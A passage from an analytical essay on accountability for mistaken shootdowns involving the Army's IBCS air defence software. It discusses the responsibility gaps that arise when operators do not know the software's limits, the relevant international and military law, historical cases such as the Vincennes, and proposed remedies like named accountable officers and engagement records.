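This is the most convincing version of the criticism for IBCS. In the example, the designers know that the software can't correct a bad heading without enough readings from a second radar, but they consider firing decisions the Army's responsibility. The engagement officer accepts responsibility for the shot but believes that several radars always support a composite track. If no commander or trainer tells the officer about the software's limit, there is a gap in responsibility even though every job is assigned to someone.

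There is no public evidence that real IBCS units have such a gap. The risk is probably greatest in newly converted units, where officers have the authority from the first day but have seen few of the system's failures.

The two conditions can also justify decisions made in advance, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not insist on a human decision right before each attack. A commander who understands the software and limits it to a suitable time, place and kind of target may exercise more control than an operator who presses a button as soon as a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold operators responsible for checking beforehand, as a pilot does, that their equipment will let them do their duty. Designers must make that check possible. An engagement officer could therefore be at fault for never learning what a composite track is, but not for failing to find information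 that the display hid.

### What the law covers

A mistaken shot can break military rules without being a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians. A crew that honestly mistakes an airliner for a missile lacks that intent, and a mistake of fact can rule out guilt when it removes the intent the crime requires. Some international judgments have accepted recklessness as enough, so an officer who fired without caring what the target was might not have this defense. Poland has joined the Rome Statute, but the United States has not.

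Killing a pilot from one's own side is mainly a matter for national military law, which can punish carelessness. An American court-martial can convict service members of dereliction of duty for neglecting duties they knew or should have known about. Prosecutors still have to prove the case against an individual, which is difficult when many people contributed. In April 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, while an Air Force radar plane was supposed to be controlling the airspace. The only person court-martialed, an officer on the radar plane, was acquitted.

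Command responsibility has a narrower meaning in international criminal law than in everyday military speech, where an officer may "take responsibility" for anything that happens in a unit. The legal doctrine makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. If the engagement officer made an honest mistake and committed no crime, the battalion commander is not liable under this doctrine. A software error alone does not make the commander liable under it either, because software is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. Commanders can still be guilty through their own acts, for instance by ordering crews to fire at everything in a known airliner route.

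State responsibility avoids the problem of many hands almost entirely. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, so a victim's government must show that the conduct broke an international obligation, but not which soldier or line of code caused the harm. The state then owes reparation, which can include compensation, but nobody goes to prison. Poland could not avoid responsibility for a Polish battery's mistake by blaming American software. State responsibility does little for a pilot killed by their own country's forces, since there is usually no other state to make a claim.

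States also settle such cases without admitting fault. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

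Developers are harder to hold liable in court. Relatives of the airliner's victims sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air defense system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because American law bars such claims when they arise from combat, and it applied the same protection to the contractors. American service members generally cannot sue their own government for service-related injuries. The Army can reject defective software or make the contractor fix it, but victims have little control over whether it does.

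### What would help?

The simplest measure is to name one officer responsible for each launcher at each moment and to log every handover. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a comparable Australian policy for military AI. Each AI-enabled function must have an identifiable Accountable Officer, who cannot transfer that accountability to a technology. Officers must document every delegation and every transfer between them. For IBCS, such a rule would help most when a network splits and two operations centers can reach the same launcher. It would not give the named officer better information, and by itself it could make it easier to blame that officer for failures they had little control over.

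Beside the hostile label, the display could warn that one radar had supplied most of the track and that the software had not confirmed that radar's alignment. This would give the person making the decision some of the designers' knowledge. In the example, it might have led either officer to call the air control center. In a raid of 20 missiles, though, crews would have little time to read such warnings, and they would learn to ignore them if most of the warnings turned out not to matter.

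Commanders could also require a second, independent source, such as a voice check with the control center, before anyone fires at a track that might be a crewed aircraft. This would probably have saved the fighter. It would also delay some shots at real missiles, and the commander would have to decide how many such delays to risk. The commander is better placed to make that decision than the engagement officer because the commander has days to think about it rather than seconds.

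A good record would need the picture each operations center's crew saw, because IBCS centers have sometimes shown different tracks. It would also need the radar readings, the recommendation, any alternatives and the time of each human action. The Senate's draft defense bill would require such records for autonomous weapons, but the requirement might not cover IBCS if the Pentagon classes it as semi-autonomous. Records make a shot easier to reconstruct, but they can't show what an officer noticed or believed, or settle how much care was reasonable in 15 seconds. If only the Army and its contractor can see the records, outsiders will still have to trust their account.

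Investigators should look at the rules, training and software before anyone announces a punishment, but they should also be willing to name individuals. Thompson criticizes the commission on the September 11 attacks for deliberately avoiding this, because an account that leaves out individuals is a poor guide for the next official in the same job. He would then make a standing body responsible for finding structural faults and proposing changes. For IBCS, that body could follow up on near misses and check whether the Army had fixed the causes, but it could do nothing about a shot already in progress. It would have to be independent of the program and still know it well, which is difficult because most of the experts work for the Army or Northrop Grumman.

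Compensation without proof of fault would help families who might otherwise wait years for courts or governments to determine who was responsible. The government whose forces fired would pay because they caused the harm, whichever soldier, officer or engineer made the mistake. Paying families would not prevent another shootdown, and a government might be tempted to pay without explaining the cause.
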